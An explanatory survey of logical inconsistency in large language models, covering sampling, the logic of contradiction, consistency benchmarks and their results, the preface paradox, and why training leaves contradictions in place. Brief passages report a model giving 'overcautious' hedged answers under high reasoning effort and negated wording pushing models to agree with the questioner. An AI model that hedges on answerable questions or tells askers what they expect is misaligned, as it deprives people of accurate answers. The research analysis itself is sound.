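# Logical inconsistency in large language models: causes, internal representations, and its relation to hallucination and robustness

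## What does it mean for a language model to contradict itself?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. It is logically inconsistent when two or more of its answers cannot all be true. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites the example of Meta's LLaMa-2 70b, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Someone who asked only one of these questions would have had no sign of the contradiction.

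Logical inconsistency is related to two better-known topics, hallucination and robustness. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the supplied text. A model is robust if it still gives the right answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Some researchers also look for the origin of contradictions inside the model using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers the model computes.

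### From prompt to answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a language model produces a response. The system splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through the layers of a neural network, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers at the layers are the model's internal representations, also called hidden states or activations. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the response.

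The way it picks can produce contradictions by itself. The network gives each candidate token *i* a score *u*ᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary, where the text so far is "So long and thanks for". At τ = 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, so a system that samples from these probabilities will often continue the same prompt in different ways. At τ = 0.1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.95. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so returns the same string for the same context.

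Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it. At that setting, a changed answer is more likely to come from the changed wording than from chance, although chance is still possible. Vinay (2025) notes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that repeated runs can differ markedly even on prompts that should give a fixed result.

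Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and a prompt does not change them. During a conversation, the system includes the earlier turns in the model's context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model loses whatever it picked up from a conversation once the conversation ends. Unless a product adds some kind of memory, two questions in separate conversations therefore share only the weights and any standing instructions that the operator places before every prompt, and no step compares the second answer with the first.

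### The logic involved

Two statements contradict each other when no situation makes both true. "The ground is wet" contradicts its negation, "the ground is not wet", which is true exactly when the first statement is false. The rule "if it is raining, the ground is wet" and the statement "it is raining" together entail "the ground is wet", because whenever the first two are true, so is the third. The rule (*p* → *q*) is true in exactly the same circumstances as its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining" (¬*q* → ¬*p*). The converse, "if the ground is wet, it is raining", is a different claim, and it is false when a sprinkler has wet the ground and it is not raining.

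A contradiction can involve more than two answers. Macaw, a question-answering model, answered "yes" when asked whether a magpie is a bird, "yes" when asked whether a bird has wings, and "no" when asked whether a magpie has wings. The three answers are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent. Finding such cases takes a lot of work because a tester has to examine triples of questions, and Cheng and colleagues observe that the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of questions. Macaw's answers also contradict each other only if "a bird has wings" means that every bird has wings. In everyday English, general statements like this can have exceptions, and some apparent contradictions disappear when exceptions are allowed.

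### Where contradictions occur

Both parts of a contradiction may appear in a single response. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes a summary that gives a person's birth year as 1980 and later as 1975. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a response as inconsistent if, when it is split into elementary propositions ε₁, ε₂ and so on, at least two of them contradict each other. This definition misses contradictions that arise only from three or more propositions together, such as the three magpie statements, because no two of them contradict each other.

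In a longer conversation, a model may contradict something it said in an earlier turn. Vinay attributes this to a lack of global memory, arguing that a model generates each output independently of its past assertions. That is too strong for an ordinary chat, because the earlier turns are in the context when the model generates the later one. The explanation fits better when a conversation has grown so long that its beginning has dropped out of the context, or when several models work together and each has access only to its own part. A change of answer between turns can also be appropriate if the user has supplied new information or the model has corrected a mistake.

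When the queries are separate, neither answer is in the context of the other, and nothing happens between them that could explain a change. Any agreement or disagreement must therefore come from the model's weights, the wording of the queries and random sampling. The albatross and magpie cases are of this kind, as are most of the systematic tests.

### The common form of the tests

A tester asks the model a question *x* and a rewritten version of it, *T*(*x*). Logic determines in advance how the answers *f*(*x*) and *f*(*T*(*x*)) must relate. They may have to be the same or opposite, or the first may have to imply the second.

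Gu and Chen's benchmark consists of question families. Each family has a base question and four rewritten versions whose correct answers follow from the base answer. In one family, the model gets the rule about rain and wet ground and the fact that it is raining, and must answer whether the ground is wet. The correct answer is "yes". It stays "yes" when the contrapositive replaces the rule, when the question is whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet, and when the question is rephrased in the passive voice. It changes to "no" when the question is whether the ground is not wet. Family consistency is the share of families in which the model answers every version correctly.

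The validity of such a test depends on the quality of its rewritings. People rarely ask doubly negated questions, and a plain "no" to a negative question can be ambiguous even between native speakers. Gu and Chen audited the families by hand but did not separately study how natural the sentences sound, so some of the failures they attribute to logic may instead come from difficulty with odd English.

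To be consistent, a model that answers "yes" to "this material is iron" must also answer "yes" to "this material is metal", but if it answers "no" to the first, it can give either answer to the second. The usual measure, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, is therefore the share of rules the model breaks among those whose premise it has affirmed. A model that answered "no" to everything would break none, so the measure means little without an accuracy score. The studies in the survey report both. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the same requirements as constraints on a whole set of queries: the model must judge exactly one of *p* and ¬*p* true, and it must judge *q* true whenever it judges both *p* and *p* → *q* true.

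Three kinds of test from the literature on robustness have this form too, though their authors seldom speak of logic. They mostly check for sameness, and they differ in how the tester arrives at *T*:

- In a paraphrase test, a rule or a prepared list supplies the rewordings before anyone has seen the model's answers.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained, such as a familiar question in a rare dialect or with unusual spelling. One yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.
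- In an adversarial test, a person or a program searches through the permitted changes for one that makes the model fail.

*C*(*x*, *T*) is 1 if the required relation holds and 0 if it fails. A paraphrase score is the average of *C* over the chosen rewordings, and an adversarial score is the minimum of *C* over the permitted ones. The minimum over a set cannot exceed the average over that set, so a model can do well on paraphrases and still fail under attack on nearly every question. OOD tests may report either an average or a minimum, and differ from paraphrase and adversarial tests in the region *T* comes from.

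The fit is imperfect. OOD often refers to a new subject rather than new wording, as in Vinay's entry on inputs from unfamiliar or highly specialised fields. The tester then has no familiar *x* for comparison and can only check the answer against the known truth. Some attacks also change the content. Cossio describes prompts containing fabricated details, which the model then elaborates on. The relation in this case is that a false detail in the prompt should not change the correct answer.

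Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reverse the adversarial search. When a model gets a question wrong, they look for any rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings that brings out the right answer without adding information. They had 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten were enough for the verdicts to stop changing.

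### Consistency and accuracy

A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be false. The table uses the question "Is a whale a mammal?" and a rewording that should receive the same answer. The last column follows Kim and colleagues, who use "hallucination" only for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing any doubt.

| Case | "Is a whale a mammal?" (standard wording) | "Do whales belong to the mammals?" | Result on an ordinary accuracy test | Label in Kim and colleagues' scheme |
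|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Yes | Yes | Right | Not a hallucination |
| Consistent and wrong | No | No | Wrong | Confabulation, if every other variant also brings a flat "no" |
| Inconsistent, right on the standard wording | Yes | No | Right | Not a hallucination |
| Inconsistent, wrong on the standard wording | No | Yes | Wrong | Semantic illusion |

An ordinary benchmark asks each question only in its standard wording, so it cannot distinguish a model that is consistently right from one that happens to be right on that wording. A consistency test compares a model's answers only with each other, so a model that denies that whales are mammals gets full marks if it does so under every phrasing. A wrong answer that the model repeats however the question is phrased is a persistent error. An answer that changes with the wording is prompt-sensitive, whether it is right or wrong.

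The two inconsistent cases differ only in which wording the tester chose as the standard. Swapping the two questions would swap the labels, even though the model's answers stay the same. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, a question that the model answers correctly on the original prompt never counts as a hallucination, even if the model answers every paraphrase incorrectly. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem for the scheme, because random guessing would almost certainly produce at least one right answer in ten attempts. A single correct answer is better evidence of stored knowledge when the answer is a name or a date.

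Cheng and colleagues write that users can verify logically consistent models directly, without complicated benchmarks. Users can tell from a contradiction that at least one answer is false, even if they don't know which, but answers that agree may still all be false. The survey and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also make consistency harder to distinguish from truth by counting agreement with a knowledge base as a form of logical consistency. Under that broader definition, the model that always denies that whales are mammals would count as inconsistent.

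Family consistency is also a mixed measure, because it requires every version to be answered *correctly*. A model that gave matching wrong answers to the base question and all four rewritings would fail the family without contradicting itself. The gap between accuracy on the base questions and family consistency is easier to interpret, because it is the share of families in which the model was right on the standard wording and wrong on at least one rewriting. Gu and Chen tested GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning in April 2026 and found a gap of 38.6 percentage points.

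### Whether self-contradiction is a hallucination

Surveys disagree on where logical inconsistency belongs among the types of hallucination. Li and colleagues make it one of three main types, next to factual errors and failures to follow the user's instructions. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for LLM applications, lists it as one of five. Others place it under "faithfulness", a broader category for output that departs from the instructions or text a model has received. Within that category, *HAD* (2025) has a subtype for contradictions within the output, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes conflict with text that the model has already generated. Cossio gives logical inconsistency its own category but uses the summary with two birth years as an example of a different one, intrinsic hallucination.

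Vinay distinguishes hallucination from self-contradiction, describing hallucination as factual inaccuracy and the core flaw in self-contradiction as an unstable internal picture of the world, which can be detected only by comparing turns. The need for comparison is the firmer claim, because a contradiction is a relation between statements and nobody can find it by checking one statement at a time. Whether anything unstable inside the model lies behind a given contradiction is an empirical question.

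The choice of category affects the statistics. Cossio reports that logical inconsistencies make up 19% of identified hallucination cases. *LAAF* gives no pooled frequency for its five types because the underlying studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains. The same objection applies to Cossio's 19%. Most of these taxonomies also define logical inconsistency by the content of a single output, though Cossio's includes contradictions between separate interactions. Under the narrower definitions, a model that gave the two albatross answers in different conversations would have produced one false statement but no logical inconsistency.

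## How often do models contradict themselves?

Published rates of self-contradiction range from zero to nearly 90%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from how each tester defines a case and a failure. The most detailed figures come from CRTBench, Gu and Chen's benchmark of question families, which has separate results for each model and each kind of rewriting.

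### Results from rewritten questions

CRTBench has 1,750 questions, grouped into 350 families of five. There are 50 families in each of seven categories: if-then rules, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws (which govern how "not" combines with "and" and "or"), quantifiers such as "all" and "some", multi-step inferences, nested negation, and conditional fallacies. A conditional fallacy is an invalid argument that looks valid, such as "if it is a dog, it is a mammal; it is a mammal; so it is a dog". The model must answer every question with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

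This family comes from the nested-negation category:

| Version | What the question asks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Whether it is true that cats are mammals | Yes |
| Double negation | Whether it is "NOT the case that it is NOT true" that they are | Yes |
| Triple negation | The same as the double negation, with one more "NOT the case" added | No |
| "Contrapositive" | Whether a person who denied that cats are mammals would be wrong | Yes |
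| "Passive" | Whether "cats are mammals" is an accurate statement, going by established facts | Yes |

The names of the rewritings are imprecise. The base question has no if-then rule, so it has no contrapositive in the strict sense, and the "passive" version is in the active voice. The benchmark's results for "contrapositives" therefore mix true contrapositives, like the one about rain and wet ground, with other ways of placing a negation.

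Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. "High" in the table means they used the highest reasoning effort setting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Passive | Negation flip | Double negation | Contrapositive | Quantifier rewrite | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 90.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 70.0 | 85.4 |
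| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 78.3 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 83.1 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 96.9 |

On a sixth rewriting, by De Morgan's laws, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% and every other model scored 100%. With 350 families, the margin of error on GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency is about plus or minus 5 percentage points. For the five models and settings that scored between 85% and 90%, the margin is between 3 and 4 points, so their ranking is unreliable. The gap between GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini is far too large to be due to chance.

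Gu and Chen's figures for single rewritings make sense as rates of agreement, meaning the share of families in which the answer to the rewriting stood in the required relation to the base answer, whether or not the answers were right. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the rewriting right, but that share could not be larger than the share of right base answers. Every family contains a negation flip, and o4-mini scored 99.1% on negation flips but only 98.6% on the base questions. Read as rates of agreement, the figures measure self-contradiction more directly than family consistency does.

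Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict in 80 of 290 families when the contrapositive replaced the original, but in only 4 of 300 families when the rewording was "passive". Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency. That is a fair reading of the GPT-5.4-mini results, but it does not hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave consistent verdicts less often after the "passive" rewording (94.3%) than after a contrapositive, a double negation or a negation flip. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as inconsistent after the "passive" rewording as after the double negation.

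Failures also cluster by category. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning failed 47 families, including 25 of the 50 on nested negation. It passed every family on De Morgan's laws and on multi-step inference. Gu and Chen cite psycholinguistic work showing that people also struggle with nested negation, but they think the effect is much larger in language models.

The wording of a negated question may also push a model toward one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that adding a negation can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. In ordinary English, someone who asks "Is it not correct that...?" usually expects a yes. The study therefore tests each inference with "Is it true that" and "Is it false that", which are more neutral. CRTBench has no such control, so its negation results may reflect both faulty logic and a tendency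 to agree.

### Reasoning effort

Some models can generate long intermediate text before they answer, and their reasoning effort setting controls how much. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini don't do this by default. o4-mini, which was built as a reasoning model, was the most consistent model in the test.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4% and its agreement on contrapositives from 72.4% to 94.5%. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, had much less effect. It changed GPT-5.4-mini's consistency by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance, and did not change GPT-5.4's.

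GPT-5.4 passed 303 of 350 families both with and without high effort, but its scores in individual categories changed substantially. With high effort, nested negation rose from 50% to 94%, if-then rules from 86% to 100%, and conditional fallacies from 84% to 98%, while quantifier reasoning fell from 92% to 20%. Excluding quantifier reasoning, high effort raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%, slightly above o4-mini's score on the full benchmark.

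The drop on quantifiers came entirely from "Cannot be determined" answers. GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without extended reasoning and to 119 with high effort. All of these answers were wrong according to the answer key. They included answers to 24 of the 50 base questions, so in many of the 40 failed families the model had already missed the question in its standard wording. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging.

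Another possible explanation is that high effort led GPT-5.4 to apply a stricter logical convention than the answer key uses. In traditional syllogistic logic, "all A are B" implies "some A are B", because the tradition assumes that some A exist. Modern logic does not make this assumption. It reads "all A are B" as "if anything is an A, it is a B", which is true even when there are no A, as in "all unicorns have horns". Under the modern reading, "all A are B" alone does not establish whether some A are B, so "Cannot be determined" is the correct answer. The benchmark would count that answer as wrong if its key follows the traditional reading.

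This cannot be checked from the paper, because Gu and Chen don't print any of the quantifier families and promise to release the data only once a venue accepts the work. But a difference of convention cannot explain everything. A question and its double negation have the same answer under either reading, yet GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 base questions and 38 of their double negations, so its answer changed in at least 14 of the 50 families. Only 5 of its 119 such answers were to contrapositive versions, so at least 19 families changed between the base question and the contrapositive.

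A second benchmark makes the explanation more plausible. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, tested eight models on inferences from a single sentence of the form "all S are P", "no S are P", "some S are P" or "some S are not P". In one of their tasks, the model must assume that one such sentence is true and judge whether another is true, false or undetermined. Their key is traditional. Twelve pairings are possible, and in exactly four of them the key's answer depends on there being some S:

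| Assumed true | To be judged | Traditional answer | Modern answer | o3's accuracy under the traditional key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P | Some S are P | True | Undetermined | 38.0% |
| All S are P | No S are P | False | Undetermined | 22.8% |
| No S are P | Some S are not P | True | Undetermined | 28.6% |
| No S are P | All S are P | False | Undetermined | 35.6% |

On the eight pairings where the two conventions agree, OpenAI's o3 scored between 98.8% and 100%. Jiang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that models switch between reasoning from structure and matching surface patterns. For o3, at least, the simpler reading is that it mostly used the modern convention. But when asked to perform conversion, the traditional operation that turns "all S are P" into "some P are S", o3 gave the traditional result 96.8% of the time, although that step also requires some S to exist.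 The name of the operation may have prompted it to apply the textbook rule. Whatever the reason, o3 assumed that some S exists in one task and usually didn't in the other, which is also inconsistent, though less serious than affirming and denying the same sentence.

Another answer in the same benchmark's key is questionable. Under the key, "no S are P" has no valid contraposition, an operation that swaps the two terms and negates both. Yet the benchmark's own rules allow one. "No fish are mammals" becomes "all fish are non-mammals". The key accepts swapping the terms of an "all" sentence if "all" is weakened to "some", which gives "some non-mammals are fish". That then becomes "some non-mammals are not non-fish". A model that reached this answer would get no credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.4% on the transformation tasks as a whole but 10.0% on the 50 items of this type, and the low score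 may be due as much to the key as to the model.

Weaker models also make errors that differences in convention can't explain. GPT-4.1 scored 60.6% on the transformation tasks and Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.4%, and many of the errors Jiang and colleagues counted were dropped negations and wrong quantifiers. But all these scores measure whether individual answers are right, so a low score does not by itself show that a model contradicts itself.

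For tasks that don't involve quantifiers, most evidence suggests that extended reasoning reduces contradictions, but there are exceptions. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* covers four models and finds that chain-of-thought prompting reduced contradictions between deductive answers but increased them between abductive ones, where the task is to find the best explanation for a set of facts. Changing the configuration between related queries roughly doubled the rate of contradictions.

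### Why other tests give other rates

ConsistencyBench, described in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, compares a model's answers to logically linked questions. It has 1,904 questions in 493 sets. A set might ask about a conditional and its contrapositive, or about a chain of steps and its conclusion. The paper tests 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.0% accuracy on single questions and 46.7% consistency on whole sets. Across all the models, the gap between the two figures was 36 to 57 percentage points.

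ECF-Bench tests how often a model affirms every premise of a valid argument in separate queries and then denies the conclusion. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* reports failure rates from 17% to 58% for seven models on 3,200 groups of questions, depending on the number of steps and the kind of logic. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the rates, but not to zero. The better performers include GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so these figures describe an older generation of models.

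Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, give the model a case file, such as a set of scheduling constraints or access rules, and ask five to eight questions about it. The model labels each statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it, or unknown. The test translates the file and the answers into formal logic, and a solver (a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true) checks the whole. At the start the file's premises φ(*P*) make up the "belief state", and each answer adds a commitment ψ:

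*B*ₜ = φ(*P*) ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ ... ∧ ψₜ

The set is consistent if the final *B* can be true. When the models answered each question separately, 56% of the sets were consistent. Using the solver to check and repair the answers raised this to 94%.

This notion of consistency differs from the one in CRTBench. A model can pass with several wrong answers if they are consistent with each other and with the file. "Unknown" adds no commitment, so a model that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed when consistency improved. Because the premises are part of the belief state, a single answer that contradicts the file is enough to fail a set, even if it agrees with all the model's other answers.

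The widest range of scores comes from the plainest questions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models which of two things came earlier in time, or which of two American cities or states lies further east or north. They put the question for every pair in both orders. Each answer becomes an arrow from one item to the other. If the answers are consistent, the items can be lined up so that all the arrows point the same way, and a loop (A before B, B before C, C before A) makes this impossible. The score is the number of arrows that point backwards in a good line-up, divided by the largest number that could ever need to:

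inconsistency = |*E*_rev| / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

With *N* = 20 items, there are 380 questions and the divisor is 190. A score of 100% would mean that half the answers have to be removed, and random answering would score close to that. Finding the best ordering is computationally very hard, so Lin and colleagues use an approximation, and their scores are upper bounds.

GPT-4o had an inconsistency rate of 0% on the positions of 20 cities, and DeepSeek-R1's rate was at most 1.1% on cities and states. DeepSeek-V2-16B's rate was 89.7% on the east-west order of the states. Many models contradicted themselves because they reversed some comparisons of negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, but not others. Reversing every such comparison would have produced a mirror image of the map, which would be wrong everywhere but fully consistent.

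Lin and colleagues also tested invented maps and a family tree. The prompt contained enough information to determine every answer, so the score is an ordinary error rate. GPT-4o made no errors when given the coordinates of each point, but was wrong more than 70% of the time when it had to work out positions from a chain of relations between neighbours. The paper reports these figures as "inconsistency" too, but they reflect how hard the inference was, not how often the model contradicted itself.

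*LogiConBench* tests whether a model can reason about the consistency of two to five given statements, which is even further from measuring self-contradiction. In one task, the model judges whether a given assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements leads to a contradiction. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast scored between about 84% and 96% on this task. In another, the model has to list every assignment that is free of contradiction. Five statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and one omission fails the whole answer. In its best setting, GPT-5 got the complete list right in 34% of cases on average, and most of the other 13 models scored below 1%. This task tests exhaustive search, so a model could do badly at it without ever contradicting itself. On older consistency datasets, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast already score above 95%.

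The tests that compare a model's answers with one another differ in almost everything that affects a rate:

| Test | One case | The case fails if | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Chen | A base question and four rewritings | Any answer is wrong | 3% to 40% of families |
| *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* | About four linked questions | The abstract gives no definition | At least 53% of sets |
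| *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* | Some premises and their conclusion | The model affirms the premises and denies the conclusion | 17% to 58% |
| Salla and colleagues | Five to eight questions on one case file | The answers clash with each other or with the file | 44% of sets, before repair |
| Lin and colleagues | All comparisons among 20 to 51 real items | Not pass or fail: counts the answers that do not fit a single order | 0% to 90% of the maximum |

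The failure rate depends heavily on the size of each case. GPT-5.4-mini's answers disagreed across a negation flip in 5.4% of families, but it failed 39.7% of families overall because it had five chances to fail in each one. The rate also depends on where the facts come from. Most of CRTBench's questions supply their premises, whereas Lin and colleagues' questions about dates and places depend on what the model has stored. o4-mini, the most consistent model on CRTBench, had an inconsistency score of 14.7% on a set of 20 art history items. GPT-4o was far more inconsistent about the dates of ancient items (13.7%) than recent ones (1.1%), as one would expect if models contradict themselves most where they have the least stored information.

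The newest models these publications name are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the publications reports results for the strongest models of December 2026. It would be unwise to apply any of the reported rates to those models, because o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini differ so much on the same questions.

### How much is ordinary error?

A low score on whole sets sounds like evidence that a model cannot keep its answers in line with each other. It may show only that the model makes mistakes. ConsistencyBench has 1,904 / 493 ≈ 3.9 questions per set. Suppose that GPT-4.1 had an 83.0% chance of getting each question right, and that an error on one question made an error on another neither more nor less likely. The share of sets without any error would then be

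0.83^3.86 ≈ 0.49

or about 49%. The reported set consistency is 46.7%. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer in it is right, then accuracy on single questions and the size of the sets account for the 36-point gap almost entirely.

It is unclear whether the condition holds, because the abstract of *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* does not define set-level consistency. A set may instead count as consistent if its answers are compatible with each other, as in the work of Salla and colleagues. Every fully correct set would still pass under that definition, as would some sets that contain errors, so at least 49% of the sets would be consistent if errors were independent. GPT-4.1 would then do slightly worse than the calculation predicts.

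The same accuracy could have produced very different shares of error-free sets. GPT-4.1 made about 324 errors, which would have left about 83% of the sets error-free if they had been concentrated in as few sets as possible, but only 34% if each had fallen in a different set.

On CRTBench, GPT-5.4-mini kept 60.3% of the families intact. If it had been as accurate on the rewritings as on the base questions, independent errors would have left about 95% intact (0.989⁵). The rewritings were harder, so accuracy on the base questions does not explain the failures. However, multiplying the base accuracy by the agreement rates for the four kinds of rewriting in each family gives about 59%, close to the actual figure. Family consistency therefore adds little to the separate rates, although it makes the same results look more alarming.

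The contradictions are real, but the pattern of errors is weak evidence that they come from a lack of coordination between answers rather than from firmly held false beliefs. Someone with a settled but mistaken picture of a subject would tend to get a whole set of linked questions wrong together, because each answer would follow from the same mistake. Their errors would cluster, so far more sets would be free of error than the calculation predicts. The models' errors instead fall as if they were independent, as one would expect if nothing tied one answer to the next. The evidence is weak because the calculation uses averages over many kinds of question.

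### When a contradiction is reasonable

Another objection to these tests, from philosophy, is that a sensible person can have beliefs that cannot all be true. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines a writer who has checked each statement in a book, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and believes each one. But readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one statement in this book is false. The beliefs *s*₁, *s*₂, ..., *s*ₙ and ¬(*s*₁ ∧ *s*₂ ∧ ... ∧ *s*ₙ) are inconsistent, yet the writer has good grounds for each one.

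Probability explains why. Call the chance that a statement is false its uncertainty. Adams and Levine, who studied how doubt passes from premises to conclusions, state the relevant theorem: the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In symbols, for premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and conclusion *c*,

1 − P(*c*) ≤ (1 − P(*p*₁)) + ... + (1 − P(*p*ₙ))

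A reasoner that is moderately unsure of many premises can reasonably answer "yes" to each one separately and "no" to the conclusion that depends on them all. If it is 90% sure of each of five premises, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% if they are independent, but it could be as low as 50%, which favors neither answer. With a sixth such premise, the lower bound drops to 40%, and "no" can be the better answer. ECF-Bench counts this pattern as a failure, and the rates it reports vary with the depth of the reasoning. Some of the failures at greater depth may come from this kind of accumulated uncertainty.

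Philosophers disagree about whether such a set of beliefs is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces the debate to Henry Kyburg, who in 1961 described a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but one is certain to win. Kyburg rejected the principle that anyone who rationally believes *p* and rationally believes *q* must also rationally believe "*p* and *q*". On his view, a person can rationally hold beliefs that cannot all be true, but cannot rationally hold a single belief that contradicts itself.

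Makinson at first resisted this, suggesting that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the collection is not. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when one may keep them.

One objection is that this view tolerates too much inconsistency. Most philosophical paradoxes are small sets of plausible statements that cannot all be true, and if such sets were harmless, nobody would need to solve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kyburg could reply that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread thinly over many beliefs but becomes a problem when it is concentrated in a few.

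If *n* statements cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible situation, so their probabilities add up to at most *n* − 1. Their average probability is therefore at most (*n* − 1)/*n*. For the five premises and the denial of their conclusion, *n* is 6 and the limit is about 83%. For three statements the limit is about 67%, and for two it is 50%.

A reasoner should answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question if it thinks "yes" is more likely, even at 51%. Three statements that cannot all be true can each be more likely than not. For example, a reasoner could coherently be 60% confident that a magpie is a bird, 60% that every bird has wings, and 60% that a magpie does not have wings. Macaw, the question-answering model in the magpie example, could in principle have had such probabilities, although it would have to be strangely unsure about birds. The same explanation could apply to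 the loops in the study by Lin and colleagues, and it is more plausible when the dates are obscure. A reasoner can coherently be 60% sure that A came before B, 60% sure that B came before C, and 60% sure that C came before A.

A coherent reasoner cannot consider a statement and its negation both more likely than not, however little it knows about the subject. The albatross answers break this rule. So does a model that answers "A came before B", then answers "B came before A" when the question names B first. Affirming "this material is iron" while denying "this material is metal" also breaks it, because a statement must be at least as probable as any other that implies it. The same test applies to answers given as probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI forecaster that assigned each of the two main American parties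 a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. Someone who bet against both forecasts would have made a profit whichever party won.

The preface paradox also does not apply when the premises are stipulated. In a question that begins "If it is raining, the ground is wet. It is raining.", the premises are not open to doubt, and neither are the case files of Salla and colleagues. A model that denies what follows from such premises has reasoned badly, no matter how many premises there are.

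The calculation shows that if a model's errors are independent, a score for whole sets may contain no more information than the error rate. But a model that answers "yes" to both a statement and its negation still contradicts itself, even if one answer was a random slip.

CRTBench's agreement rates for negation flips and double negations come closest to counting contradictions of this kind. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with its own base answer in 19 of 350 families when the question was negated once and in 54 when it was negated twice. The counts were 5 and 24 for GPT-5.4, also without extended reasoning, and 3 and 7 for o4-mini. In some cases the model may have answered "Yes" to one version and "Cannot be determined" to the other. That is a milder conflict than "Yes" and "No", but the two answers still cannot both be right. Other disagreements may be due to awkward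 English. Even with all these cases included, the rates for o4-mini are 0.9% and 2.0%.

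## Why does training not make a model's answers agree?

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights until the model predicts large amounts of text well, and post-training adjusts them further so that the model answers the way its developers want. Neither stage normally compares the model's answers to different questions, so contradictions can survive training. This alone does not explain why a particular contradiction arises.

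### What the pretraining objective leaves out

Take a training document *d* with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Its loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next:

ℓ(*d*) = −log *p*(*x*₁) − log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − ... − log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ₋₁)

The total loss is the sum over all documents, and each term in it depends on one document only. To penalize contradictions directly, the loss would need a term that contains two answers at once, such as

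[*P*(yes | *q*) + *P*(yes | ¬*q*) − 1]²

This term is zero when the probabilities of answering "yes" to a question and "yes" to its negation add up to 1. The standard loss has no comparable term.

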